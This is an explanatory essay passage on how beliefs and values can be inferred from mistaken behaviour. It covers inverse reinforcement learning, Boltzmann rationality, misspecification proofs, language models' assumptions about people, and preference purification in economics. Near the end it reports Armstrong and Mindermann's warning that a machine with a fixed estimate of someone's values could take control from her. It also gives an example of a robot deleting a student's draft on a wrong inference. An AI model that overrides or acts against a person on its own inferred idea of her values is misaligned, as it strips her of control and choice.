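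The slogan is right that if I keep my opinion after hearing yours, I must think you have gone wrong somewhere, unless I put our disagreement down to different priors. But I can think someone has made a mistake and still have a high opinion of her. Hanson himself gives the best reason in *We Agree On So Much*, where he notes that misjudging a single bit of relevant information can produce a large apparent disagreement. Suppose two people think a claim is as likely as not, and then learn something that should double the odds in its favour. If one of them mistakes it for evidence against the claim and halves the odds instead, they will end up at 67 and 33 per cent. Almost anyone can make one such mistake, so Hanson suggests that we be lenient with ourselves and others.

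"Disrespect" can also mean refusing to treat someone as a person to reason with, which Strawson called leaving the participant stance. People can disagree without doing this. Ruth's sister shows Ruth more respect of this kind if she says "I think you're wrong, and here is why" than if she pretends to agree to avoid an argument.

Caplan says that most of his allies are irrational and negligent too, but clears himself of negligence because he weighs every sentence and bets on his beliefs. Cowen and Hanson warn about this sort of favourable self-assessment, because people who want to justify a disagreement can choose whichever signs of good reasoning favour them. Betting is a better sign than most, because other people can check the results. In *On Disagreement, Again*, Hanson suggests a harder test: whether a person reliably defers to people who do better than she does by her own measures.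 Caplan doesn't consider Krugman's greater intelligence enough reason to defer to him.

Hanson's view in that essay is more moderate than the slogan. He thinks a person can justifiably disagree with people of similar expertise if she can identify a strong, specific reason why the topic disrupts their thinking. For example, his wife sometimes wakes him to say that he is snoring, and he denies it, half asleep. She can be confident that he is wrong because she is more awake than he is, and she need not think less of him. He adds that it isn't enough to assume that one's opponents must be biased in some way one can't yet see.

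Some philosophers, including Machuca (2024) in *Disagreement*, instead favour suspending judgement when we find that others disagree with us. If the sisters did this, neither would claim to be the better judge, but they would still have to decide whether their father can safely cook for himself.

Ruth's sister has a specific reason to disagree, because Ruth is relying on their father's chat with an old friend, which is weak evidence that he is well. Ruth may also have a specific reason, if her sister found the signs more alarming than they were because she heard about them all at once. Neither has to think the other is dishonest. They could write down what they expect a memory test to show, then ask their father to take one.

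## How can beliefs and values be inferred from behaviour that contains mistakes?

A memory test might settle whether the sisters' father is ill, but Ruth's sister has to infer what Ruth believes and wants from what she says and does, and some of what Ruth does will be a mistake. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) face the same problem when they want a machine to serve a person's real aims. They have stated the problem mathematically, so they can calculate how much a wrong assumption about a person's mistakes distorts an estimate of her values.

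### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Its designers specify a reward function, which assigns a number to everything that might happen. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program instead records what someone does and searches for the reward function that best explains it. Economists similarly infer what shoppers prefer from what they buy.

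Researchers want to infer beliefs and values from imperfect behaviour because good reward functions are hard to write by hand. If an engineer gives a cleaning robot one point for every gram of dust it collects, the robot can score highly by emptying its bag on the carpet and collecting the same dust again. It may be easier to show the robot how people clean and let it infer what they are trying to achieve.

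Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two purposes for inferring a reward function from behaviour. An engineer who wants a machine to imitate an expert pilot doesn't need to know what the pilot cares about, as long as the machine flies well. Someone who wants to learn a person's preferences needs the true reward function. Copying is not enough for this, because a robot that copies a cook who burns the onions will burn them too, and it will have no behaviour to copy in a kitchen where she has never cooked.

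Either way, the program needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how people's values lead to their actions. The simplest model is that people always do what is best by their own values. This rules out mistakes, so most researchers use a model that allows for some.

### Boltzmann rationality

The most popular choice is Boltzmann rationality, a formula borrowed from physics in which people choose better options more often, but not always:

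P(option) ∝ exp(β × value of the option)

The number β measures how reliably a person chooses well. If β is 0, she chooses at random. As β grows, she comes closer to always taking the best option.

Suppose a woman eats at the same restaurant every Friday and orders dessert 70 per cent of the time. In this model, the ratio of the two probabilities depends only on β and on how much more she values having dessert than not having it:

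0.7 / 0.3 = exp(β × gap in value)

The natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3 is 0.85, so the gap is 0.85/β. If β is 1, dessert is worth 0.85 points more to her than no dessert, and if β is 0.1, it is worth 8.5 points more. Her orders alone don't determine β, but the gap is positive whatever β is.

Now suppose she regrets every dessert, because she sleeps badly afterwards and had meant to skip it. The model still implies that she is better off with dessert, and observing another ten years of Fridays would only make that estimate more precise. Boltzmann rationality treats mistakes as random, but only systematic mistakes can lead someone to choose the worse of two options more than half the time.

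A model can predict behaviour well and still be wrong about values. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program could correctly predict every cigarette he smokes but wrongly conclude that he wants to be a smoker.

### Modelling the mistake

The alternative is to include the mistake in the model. One well-studied mistake is hyperbolic discounting, in which people give too much weight to whatever comes soonest. In a simple version, a person divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + d. She will take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 feels like $55. But she will prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because these feel like $3.44 and $3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

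The same formula, with hours in place of days, can explain the desserts. Suppose each dessert gives the woman 6 points of pleasure at once and takes away 10 points an hour later, so it is worth −4 points to her overall. At the table, however, the later loss feels like only 5 points, so dessert seems worth 1 point more than going without. If β is 0.85, she will order it 70 per cent of the time.

Both models fit her Fridays equally well, but they make different predictions about other choices. Suppose the restaurant took dessert orders an hour before serving. Under the second model, which includes discounting, the pleasure would feel like 3 points and the cost like 3.33, so she would order dessert only 43 per cent of the time. Under the first model, which has no discounting, she would still order it 70 per cent of the time. A researcher who wants to know whether temptation explains her behaviour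 can therefore learn more by changing when she chooses than by watching more Fridays.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman wrote a program that infers a person's values, beliefs and biases together. It uses Bayes' rule to compare many hypothetical people, who differ in what they like, what they believe, how strongly they discount the future and how often they choose at random. It also distinguishes naive people, who don't foresee that they will give in to temptation, from sophisticated people, who do.

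The researchers tested the program on a simple map with two branches of a doughnut shop, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. Alice sets out for the café by the shortest route, which passes one of the doughnut shops, and she eats there instead. This is a poor plan whatever she wants, because the other doughnut shop was closer to where she started. Unless her choices are very random, the program infers that she is naive and values the café more than doughnuts, since otherwise she wouldn't have set out for it. But she can't value it much more, or she would have walked past the doughnuts.

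Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the tempting shop. The program can explain this as foresight or, if the noodle shop on her route is closed, as a false belief, because she may have set out for noodles without knowing it was shut.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. In one experiment, 120 people had already seen the figure choose the café twice and knew that the figure had accurate information. They rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. Other people without this background wrote their own explanations, and more of them mentioned a preference or a false belief. One wrote that the figure "did not know there was a closer location". For each path, the program's three most plausible kinds of explanation matched the participants'.

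In the last experiment, the figure ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. The program assigned a 59 per cent probability to the figure preferring the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the figure preferred doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three episodes, 54 per cent thought the figure preferred the café.

The agreement is weaker than it looks. With a margin of error of 7 points, 54 per cent is hardly different from an even split, and the share of people who give an answer is a different measure from one program's degree of belief in it. The participants could also have been wrong about what the figure wanted, and Evans and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need a better standard than human judgement. But the experiment does show that many people don't assume someone values most what she chooses most often.

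Ruth's sister can apply this method to beliefs. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that Ruth believes their father is ill, and then learns that Ruth hasn't phoned his doctor all month. If a daughter who believed it would phone 90 per cent of the time and one who didn't would phone 20 per cent of the time, the probability that Ruth believes it falls to 11 per cent. But people put off calls they dread. If half of the believers who would otherwise have phoned do this, the probability falls only to 41 per cent. The sister's conclusion depends heavily on how common she thinks such delays are.

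### Learning the mistakes from data

A researcher who models a person's biases may assume the wrong bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. He underestimated how long the work would take, but a program that attributed his behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might infer that he enjoys writing at night. A machine that acted on this inference might delete his draft so that he could write it again.

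Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn people's biases from data. It can't do so without assumptions, because it can't distinguish a person's values from her errors using behaviour alone. They assumed that each person plans in the same way in similar tasks. They then tried two further assumptions: that the program knows what the person wants in some of the tasks, or that the person plans nearly optimally.

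The researchers simulated twelve people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. There were six types of people, each simulated with and without random errors: perfect planners, and people who were naive about temptation, sophisticated about temptation, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. A program received 8,000 demonstrations and used a neural network to model how each person planned. The researchers then calculated how well an ideal planner would serve each person if it relied on the values the program had inferred.

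| What the program assumed or learned | Average share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that people plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learned how people plan, starting from near-perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Learned how people plan from tasks with known values | 89.5% |

Learning was better on average than either fixed assumption. But when the program had neither known values nor a starting assumption that people plan well, the average fell to 2.6 per cent.

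The neural network also planned imprecisely, which lowered its score by more than learning the biases raised it. With the perfect planner, the network recovered about 87 per cent of the possible reward, while an exact calculation recovered 98 per cent. Although the exact calculation made no allowance for bias, it also did better than the learning methods with all five biased people who made no random errors. One likely reason is that if someone eventually reaches the best square, a program can infer what she wants without understanding why she took a strange route. With random errors, the exact calculation was much less reliable, and its score dropped to about 9 per cent for two of the simulated people.

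Shah and colleagues concluded that programs would need a compromise between learning everything from data and relying on biases psychologists already know about. Later research focused on the effects of assuming the right bias or a slightly wrong one.

### Mistakes that reveal values

Chan, Critch and Dragan showed in *Human irrationality* (2021) that people who make mistakes are often easier to understand than people who never do. If a woman always chooses the better option and orders dessert every Friday, her choices show that she prefers dessert but not by how much. If she is Boltzmann-rational, how often she orders dessert shows how much more she values having it than not having it. The difference is 0.85/β if she orders it 70 per cent of the time and 2.2/β if she orders it 90 per cent of the time. Chan, Critch and Dragan proved that in some situations perfect choices reveal nothing about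 which of many possible reward functions a person has, while Boltzmann-rational choices identify it exactly.

Systematic mistakes can also help reveal a person's values. In a driving simulation, a car had to merge between two others, and a program had to infer which of four sets of values the driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever her values were. One who planned only three or five steps ahead also merged if she cared little about speed, but if she cared a lot, she left the road to overtake the car in front. The program typically gave the driver's true values a probability of 25 per cent when she planned seven steps ahead, no better than guessing. The probability was 44 per cent when she planned five steps ahead and 50 per cent when she planned three.

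Chan and colleagues found the same pattern in 20 randomly generated decision problems. They tested eight departures from perfect planning, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control, each at several strengths. With enough data, seven of the eight revealed more than perfect planning did at one or more of the strengths tested. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses.

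For these results, the researchers gave the program an exact model of the person's mistake. When they had it assume Boltzmann rationality instead, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because she hasn't noticed a large one further away. A program that assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer that she values the two rewards about equally or prefers the small one.

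The program often did much better when it modelled the person as having the right kind of bias, even if the strength was wrong. Modelling a short-sighted person as short-sighted helped even when the form of short-sightedness was wrong. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, because this would reveal more about their values. That might work in a driving simulator, but it would be dangerous on a real road if showing a car that you like to drive fast meant going off the road.

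### When a slightly wrong model gives a badly wrong answer

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters how much harm a small error does. A model can be wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed a cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

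Freedman and colleagues found that some errors of this kind do no harm on average. If the shopper would have made the same choice either way, and the robot is as likely to leave out options as to add them, the good and bad effects cancel out. In the worst cases, the best option was one that the person had never considered, and the robot could infer the opposite of her true values. Ruth's sister risks such an error if she assumes that Ruth considered having their father tested and decided against it.

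In 2023, Skalse and Abate identified which errors the standard models tolerate, assuming unlimited data. The model in which people always choose the best option tolerates none. Boltzmann rationality is much more robust. A program that assumes this model and only needs to learn which actions are best for a person will succeed even if she isn't Boltzmann-rational, as long as she sometimes takes every available action and takes the best one most often in every situation. The woman with the desserts doesn't meet this condition, because she chooses the worse option most often.

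If the program assumes Boltzmann rationality and has to rank every possible way of behaving, not just find the best, it can still get the ranking right when its value of β is wrong, but not when the assumption is wrong in any other way. This is why β didn't affect whether dessert appeared to be good for the woman.

Every standard model can yield the wrong values if it assumes the wrong discount rate, which is how fast the person's concern for the future declines, or wrongly describes how her actions affect the world. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that a discount rate close to the right one does not guarantee values close to the right ones, contrary to what Skalse and Abate had expected in 2023. The paper measures error on a scale from 0, where the inferred values rank all ways of behaving correctly, to 1,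 where they rank them in reverse. Any mistake in the discount rate, however small, can produce an error of about 0.5.

Suppose, for example, that a woman can pay 9,000 points now and receive 10,000 in a year. She values next year's points at 90 per cent of this year's, so the investment is worth nothing to her overall, and she accepts such offers half the time. A program that uses 91 per cent instead calculates that the investment is worth 100 points to her. To explain why she doesn't favour it, the program has to infer that she dislikes investing by 100 points. If most of the things she cares about are worth 5 or 10 points, a machine acting for her might give up several of them to help her avoid investing. The same small mistake would produce a larger error if the sums were larger.

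Skalse and Abate also proved that two people can behave almost identically while having very different values. In the simplest case, one woman slightly prefers cake to fruit and chooses it 50.1 per cent of the time, while another slightly prefers fruit and chooses cake 49.9 per cent of the time. A tiny error in recording what they eat would reverse the conclusion about what they prefer. This error matters little, because neither woman would mind much if she got the other dessert. It counts as a complete reversal on the scale because the scale does not measure how strongly people care overall.

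Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had reached a more hopeful conclusion. They also proved that a very small error in the model can lead to a very large error in the inferred values. But to construct such a case, they had to change the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the program had observed, which is unlikely to happen by accident. They then looked for conditions that rule such cases out, and proved that under these conditions

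average squared error in values ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of behaviour

Here c measures how sharply the person's behaviour reflects her values. The main condition is roughly that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better will never lead her to choose vanilla. When this holds, every improvement in the model lowers the limit on how wrong the inferred values can be.

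Hong and colleagues tested this on simulated people and on ten real ones, who played a computer game in which they tried to land a spacecraft on a pad. The program had to work out where the pad was from how they flew. Most players didn't correct enough for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers changed the program's model of the pilot in steps, from an expert to these players, and its estimates of the pad's position improved. They found no point at which a small error in the model led to a terrible estimate.

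Skalse and Abate object that Hong, Bhatia and Dragan measure error badly. If a program infers values that are exactly double a person's real ones, it still ranks all her options correctly, but the error can be huge on this measure. They also point out that Hong et al. assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and don't establish when their main condition holds. Hong et al. themselves found a simple navigation problem in which it fails.

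The two sets of results are compatible. In the spacecraft game, the program already knew that players wanted to land on the pad and had to infer only the pad's position, a single number. Skalse and Abate allow a person's values to take almost any form, which leaves room for inferring, say, a dislike of investing that the person doesn't have. They accept that narrowing the possibilities might avoid some of their negative results, but the true values must still be among those that remain. A slightly wrong model is therefore much less dangerous when we already know roughly what someone wants than when we know little about her values and are relying on her behaviour to reveal them.

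*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two ways to make models of people more accurate. Researchers can add known facts about human behaviour by hand, as Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did, or have a program learn a model from data, as Shah and colleagues did. Language models have since made learning from data much more practical, because their training text contains much about how people behave.

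### What language models assume about people

Developers train language models partly on people's choices between two answers. Freedman, Shah and Dragan note that the Boltzmann formula can also be used to interpret such comparisons, with the two answers as the options. But language models also learn assumptions about people from their training text, and nobody writes these down as a formula.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, tested these assumptions with 9,831 choices between gambles, each of which at least 15 people had already made. They asked several language models to predict what a person would choose. The table shows how closely the models' predictions matched the gamble with the highest average payoff and what people actually chose. OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2024.

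| Whose choices or predictions | Correlation with the highest average payoff | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.48 | – |
| GPT-4o, answering immediately | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning step by step | 0.93 | 0.64 |

When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, it predicted that people would almost always take the gamble with the highest average payoff. When asked to predict what monkeys would choose, it made predictions that were less rational but closer to what people actually chose.

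The title overstates this result in one respect. A person who takes a guaranteed $5 over a 50% chance of $11 gives up 50 cents on average, but she breaks no rule of expected utility if she values the second $5 less than the first. The correlation of 0.48 therefore reflects reasonable caution as well as error. Still, the models predicted people's choices poorly, whatever their reasons.

Liu and colleagues also tested how models infer values from choices. The models compared 47 choices between groups of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. For instance, someone who takes one sweet over two others probably likes it more than someone who takes it over nothing. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking in an earlier experiment. People's ranking correlated at 0.98 with that of a Bayesian model that assumed Boltzmann rationality. When the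 options were electric shocks, GPT-4o's correlation with people fell to 0.87.

Liu and colleagues conclude that language models interpret people much as people interpret one another, by overestimating how rational they are. This could make a model's mistakes hard to notice, because its explanation of someone's choice will sound right to a reader who makes the same mistake. They suggest training separate models to meet people's expectations and to simulate their behaviour. However, they didn't ask people to predict the choices between gambles, so they couldn't compare the models' predictions directly with human ones. Earlier research suggests that people also expect others to be less affected by risk than they are.

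Later studies have mostly examined how language models themselves choose:

- Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. In tasks about preferences, larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers. In tasks about beliefs, the most advanced models often gave rational ones.
- *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that a formula with four adjustable numbers can predict the risky choices of models trained to reason almost perfectly. The choices of conversational models were considerably less predictable.
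- *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found large differences between models. Some avoided risk more than people did, and others sought it more.

A review, *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), places the behaviour of large language models somewhere between human bias and economic rationality. These findings don't measure how well the models predict human mistakes, since a model could choose perfectly and still predict where people go wrong.

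*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) argues that language models have a built-in difficulty with such predictions. On this account, human behaviour is the rational answer plus a correction for limited computing power. A language model trained on textbooks that work out the rational answer can retrieve it without going through the limited calculation that leads people to err. This may explain why step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o's predictions so rational. But the argument doesn't rule out models learning the correction from examples. Liu and colleagues mention earlier research in which a language model trained on people's choices between gambles predicted them about as well as specialised models. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) reports that it can also help to train a language model on the kind of arithmetic needed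 to evaluate realistic gambles and delayed payments. Predictions of human choices based on that model's internal representations were better than those of many established psychological models.

Language models can also infer values that people don't have. In an experiment from *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), people had chosen 28 units of an invented currency, Tenits, over 26 units of another, Tanas. The larger number is enough to explain this choice, but in every query ChatGPT-4o concluded that people preferred Tenits as a currency. It then tended to choose Tenits itself, though less often when this cost it more. Like the robot with the peanuts, it mistook an incidental feature of the chosen option for something the person values.

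Researchers have begun to study language models' values in the way that Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman studied people's. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers to questions, allowing for errors in their decisions, and used the results to predict how they would play several economic games. In every game, all the models earned more for themselves than predicted. The account of their mistakes that fitted their answers did not fit their choices in the games.

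If Ruth's sister described the bills, the pan and the repeated story to a language model and asked what Ruth really thinks, she might well get her own inference back. She would learn more by asking what people in Ruth's position commonly overlook or put off, and checking the answer against what Ruth has done.

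## Is there a true set of preferences beneath the mistakes?

Programs that infer people's values start from an assumption about how people go wrong, such as Boltzmann rationality or hyperbolic discounting. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that without such an assumption a program cannot learn both a person's values and her mistakes from her behaviour, even if it knows exactly what she would do in every situation.

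### Five explanations of the same choices

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns her values into behaviour and contains all her skills, habits and biases. An explanation of her behaviour is a pair of the two, and it fits if

p(R) = what she does in every situation

A person's behaviour alone can't rule out any set of values. Any set of values fits her behaviour when paired with some planner, the procedure that turns values into actions, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever values it is given.

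In a simpler version of the example about the woman who regrets her desserts, she always orders dessert when the waiter asks at the table and always declines when he asks an hour ahead. Each row of the table gives a different explanation for her choices.

| Explanation | What she values | How she chooses | Best for her at the table | Best for her an hour ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 point for ordering at the table or declining an hour ahead, 0 for anything else | Takes the option with the most points | Dessert | No dessert |
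| Anti-rational | −1 point for ordering at the table or declining an hour ahead, 0 for anything else | Takes the option with the fewest points | No dessert | Dessert |
| Habit | Nothing | Orders at the table and declines an hour ahead, whatever her values | No difference | No difference |
| Temptation | 6 points from eating dessert, −10 points an hour later | Discounts later points and takes what feels best | No dessert | No dessert |
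| Reversed temptation | −6 points from eating dessert, 10 points an hour later | Discounts later points and takes what feels worst | Dessert | Dessert |

The temptation row uses the same points and hyperbolic discounting as the earlier dessert example, so dessert feels worth having when she is at the table but not an hour earlier. The last row reverses all the signs and also her way of choosing, so her behaviour stays the same.

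All five explanations predict every one of her choices, so watching her for longer can't help us decide between them. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when two scientific theories make identical predictions, we can use either one to predict. But a machine that orders her food must also choose what would be good for her, and the explanations differ on what that is. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a related proof that, whatever such a machine does, she might have values for which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

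Asking her wouldn't settle what she really prefers, because what she says is also behaviour. If she says she regrets the dessert, a planner that always does the opposite of what serves her values can explain that too. We also can't rule out such a planner by arguing that someone who always chose the worst option would have died long ago. The anti-rational woman does exactly what the rational one does, so she would live just as long.

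### Why the simplest explanation is no better

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it.

A program that contains a complete explanation of the woman's choices needs only another line or two to predict what she will do. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of her behaviour. The habit explanation is hardly longer than that description, since it adds only an instruction to ignore her values. The rational explanation adds a rule that awards a point for whatever she does, and the anti-rational one adds two minus signs. So these three explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be.

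A few numbers for pleasure, sleep and discounting are much shorter than a list of every order she would ever place, but the habit explanation can use the same numbers. It can include the whole discounting formula as a way of calculating what she will do, without treating the 6 and the −10 as things she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation of a real person would be longer, because it has to include how far each of her choices falls short of her values. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would need such details for every bias. Writing it would also require settling disputed questions, such as whether the usual choices in Allais's problem are mistakes.

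They did not prove this part of the argument, and the length of a program also depends on the programming language. But their point about reversed values doesn't depend on the sensible explanation being long. Reversing both a person's values and her way of choosing adds almost no length to a program in any ordinary language, so simplicity can't distinguish what she wants from its exact opposite.

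### Assumptions that would help

People regularly agree about what someone else wants and when that person has made a mistake. The proof also applies to human observers, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which values a person is likely to have.

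Richard Grandy's principle of humanity is one assumption that can help separate preferences from mistakes. Under this principle, we expect other people to want roughly what we would want in their place, and to make the mistakes we can imagine making. We will therefore reject the explanation that a woman always picks what feels worst. If we also assume that sincere regret usually indicates a mistake, we will think it more likely that she gave in to temptation than that she chose rationally. Shah and colleagues relied on a different assumption when they started their program from near-perfect planning.

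We might also infer what a person wants from how she reaches her decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his were even better. She calls, matching his bet so that they compare cards. She may want his money, or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by letting him win. If she estimated her chances from the cards and called because she expected to win, she wants the money. If she judged by Bob's confidence and called because she expected to lose, she wants to flatter him.

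We can tell the two explanations apart from her reasoning, but not from her call alone. To use this method on a brain, though, we would again have to interpret which activity represents an estimate of winning and which represents a wish to win.

People could still have true preferences, even if the proof is right. As with Dennett's two views of belief, a preference could be an internal fact that a person's behaviour doesn't reveal, or it could depend partly on how we interpret that person. Either way, anyone who claims to have found a person's true preferences in their choices has assumed something about what counts as a mistake.

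The question matters most when someone intends to act on the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a machine with a fixed estimate of a person's values would have a reason to take control from her whenever her choices served those values badly. Governments that want to protect people from their own mistakes face a milder version of the same problem.

### Preference purification

Economists traditionally assumed that people prefer what they choose. That assumption became hard to maintain once experiments showed that merely describing or arranging the same options differently can change what a person chooses. Many behavioural economists responded with what critics call preference purification. Dold, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Process, rationality and human wellbeing*, describe it as modelling a person as an "inner rational agent" inside an error-prone psychological shell. The inner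 agent has consistent preferences, and the economist tries to recover them by removing the effects of bias.

An economist who did this for the woman with the desserts would keep the 6 points of pleasure and the 10 points of lost sleep, and remove the discounting. Her purified preference is to skip dessert. The restaurant could help by asking for dessert orders an hour ahead. This would be a nudge, which is a change in how a choice is presented that leaves all the options open and hardly alters their cost. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudges in a 2008 book, argued that nudges can make people better off by their own judgement. Common examples are enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out, and putting fruit before cake in a cafeteria.

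In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued that psychology gives no reason to believe in the inner rational agent. They imagined a cafeteria customer who tends to take cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. Even with perfect information, unlimited attention and memory, and complete self-control, he may still feel more like cake when he sees it first, and taking it would not be an error in reasoning. Removing all his errors may therefore leave his preferences as inconsistent as before. An economist who insists that he really prefers cake or really prefers fruit has assumed that true preferences are consistent.

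In Dold and colleagues' summary, Adam Oliver calls it an "error error" to treat every inconsistency as a mistake. Even if one of two conflicting choices is mistaken, a planner may not know which. Economists who study taxes on unhealthy goods often treat people's long-run concern for the future as correct, which would favour what the woman decides an hour ahead over what she decides at the table. She may well agree, but someone who makes strict plans and is later glad to have broken them would not.

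Roberto Fumagalli defends consistency in the same collection. He argues that inconsistencies become rarer when people have experience, time and a reason to learn, and that people often revise their choices once they notice a conflict. He also argues that many apparent inconsistencies disappear if we describe the options more fully, for example by counting "cake at the front" and "cake at the back" as different options. The first two points are good reasons to think that many inconsistencies are mistakes. The last doesn't support a nudge, because it makes the customer consistent only by giving up the claim that he made a mistake, much as the rational explanation gives the woman a point for whatever she does.

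### Bernheim's defence

Douglas Bernheim, an economist who helped develop the study of welfare when people make mistakes, replied to such criticism in *In Defense of Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2021). He argued that his approach doesn't need an inner agent with consistent preferences. It relies on people's actual choices and leaves out only those where there is evidence of a mistake.

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) describe three ways a decision can go wrong. A person may misunderstand her options or their consequences, she may understand them but fail to pick the option that best serves her aims, or she may have the wrong aims. They doubt that anyone could prove the third. Suppose an economist says that people who consume sugary drinks care too little about their health. He might show that they don't know the risks, or that they never think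 about them. But if someone knows all the consequences and still thinks the drinks are worth it, the economist has no further facts to prove her wrong.

After the economist leaves out the choices people made through misunderstanding, those that remain may still conflict. In earlier work with Antonio Rangel, Bernheim proposed that one option is clearly better for a person than another only if, in the remaining choices, she never picks the second when she could have the first. If the woman with the desserts knows how badly she will sleep, neither her choice at the table nor her choice an hour ahead involves a misunderstanding, so both count. Because they conflict, they don't rank the two options and can't justify a nudge. If she doesn't know that dessert keeps her awake, her choices at the table don't count, and telling her is an obvious way to help.

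This answers much of Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's objection, but it gives no verdict in many cases where people want one. It doesn't avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because it assumes that people who understand their options usually choose what serves their aims. That assumption is normative, though much weaker than assuming an inner agent.

### Loss aversion without losses

A dispute about gambling shows how hard it can be to tell mistakes from tastes. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory describes two well-known patterns. People tend to overvalue small chances of winning and undervalue large ones, and do the reverse with losses. They also give losses more weight than gains of the same size (loss aversion). A financial adviser should respect these patterns if they are tastes, but help her clients overcome them if they are mistakes.

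Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, had people value sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 10 boxes contained $25 and the other 90 were empty. In the lottery version, participants received the contents of one box picked at random. In the version Oprea calls a mirror, they received the average of all 100 boxes, which is $2.50 for certain. Participants chose between the boxes and a series of sure amounts, and the amount at which they switched showed how much they valued the boxes. Because mirrors involve no risk, anyone who prefers more money to less should value this one at $2.50.

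Of the 673 participants, 184 took part in the main version. They showed the same pattern for mirrors as for lotteries, overvaluing the mirror worth $2.50 and undervaluing one worth $22.50. The pattern of over- and undervaluing was 97 per cent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was about 80 per cent as strong. People who showed the patterns strongly in one kind of task tended to do so in the other (a correlation of 0.62). Only 14 per cent of participants showed them in lotteries but not in mirrors, as people would if the patterns were purely tastes about risk. Oprea concluded that the patterns are largely mistakes people make when something is hard to value, and that policymakers should not treat them as preferences.

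Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, reanalysed the data and attributed the results to a confusing experiment. Three-quarters of the participants had made at least one error on the questions about how the boxes worked. Among the rest, the median participant valued mirrors correctly and valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. On the blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn added that 21 per cent of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 per cent chance of $25 above a 90 per cent chance of $25. In earlier studies, about 3 per cent had done so.

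Careless answers can produce the pattern by themselves. Suppose 80 per cent of people value every mirror exactly, and 20 per cent pick an amount at random between $0 and $25, averaging $12.50. The average answer for the $2.50 mirror will be 0.8 × 2.50 + 0.2 × 12.50 = $4.50, and for the $22.50 mirror it will be $20.50. People will seem to overvalue the first and undervalue the second, though nobody has either tendency. People who answer one kind of task carelessly probably answer the other carelessly too, which may explain the correlation.

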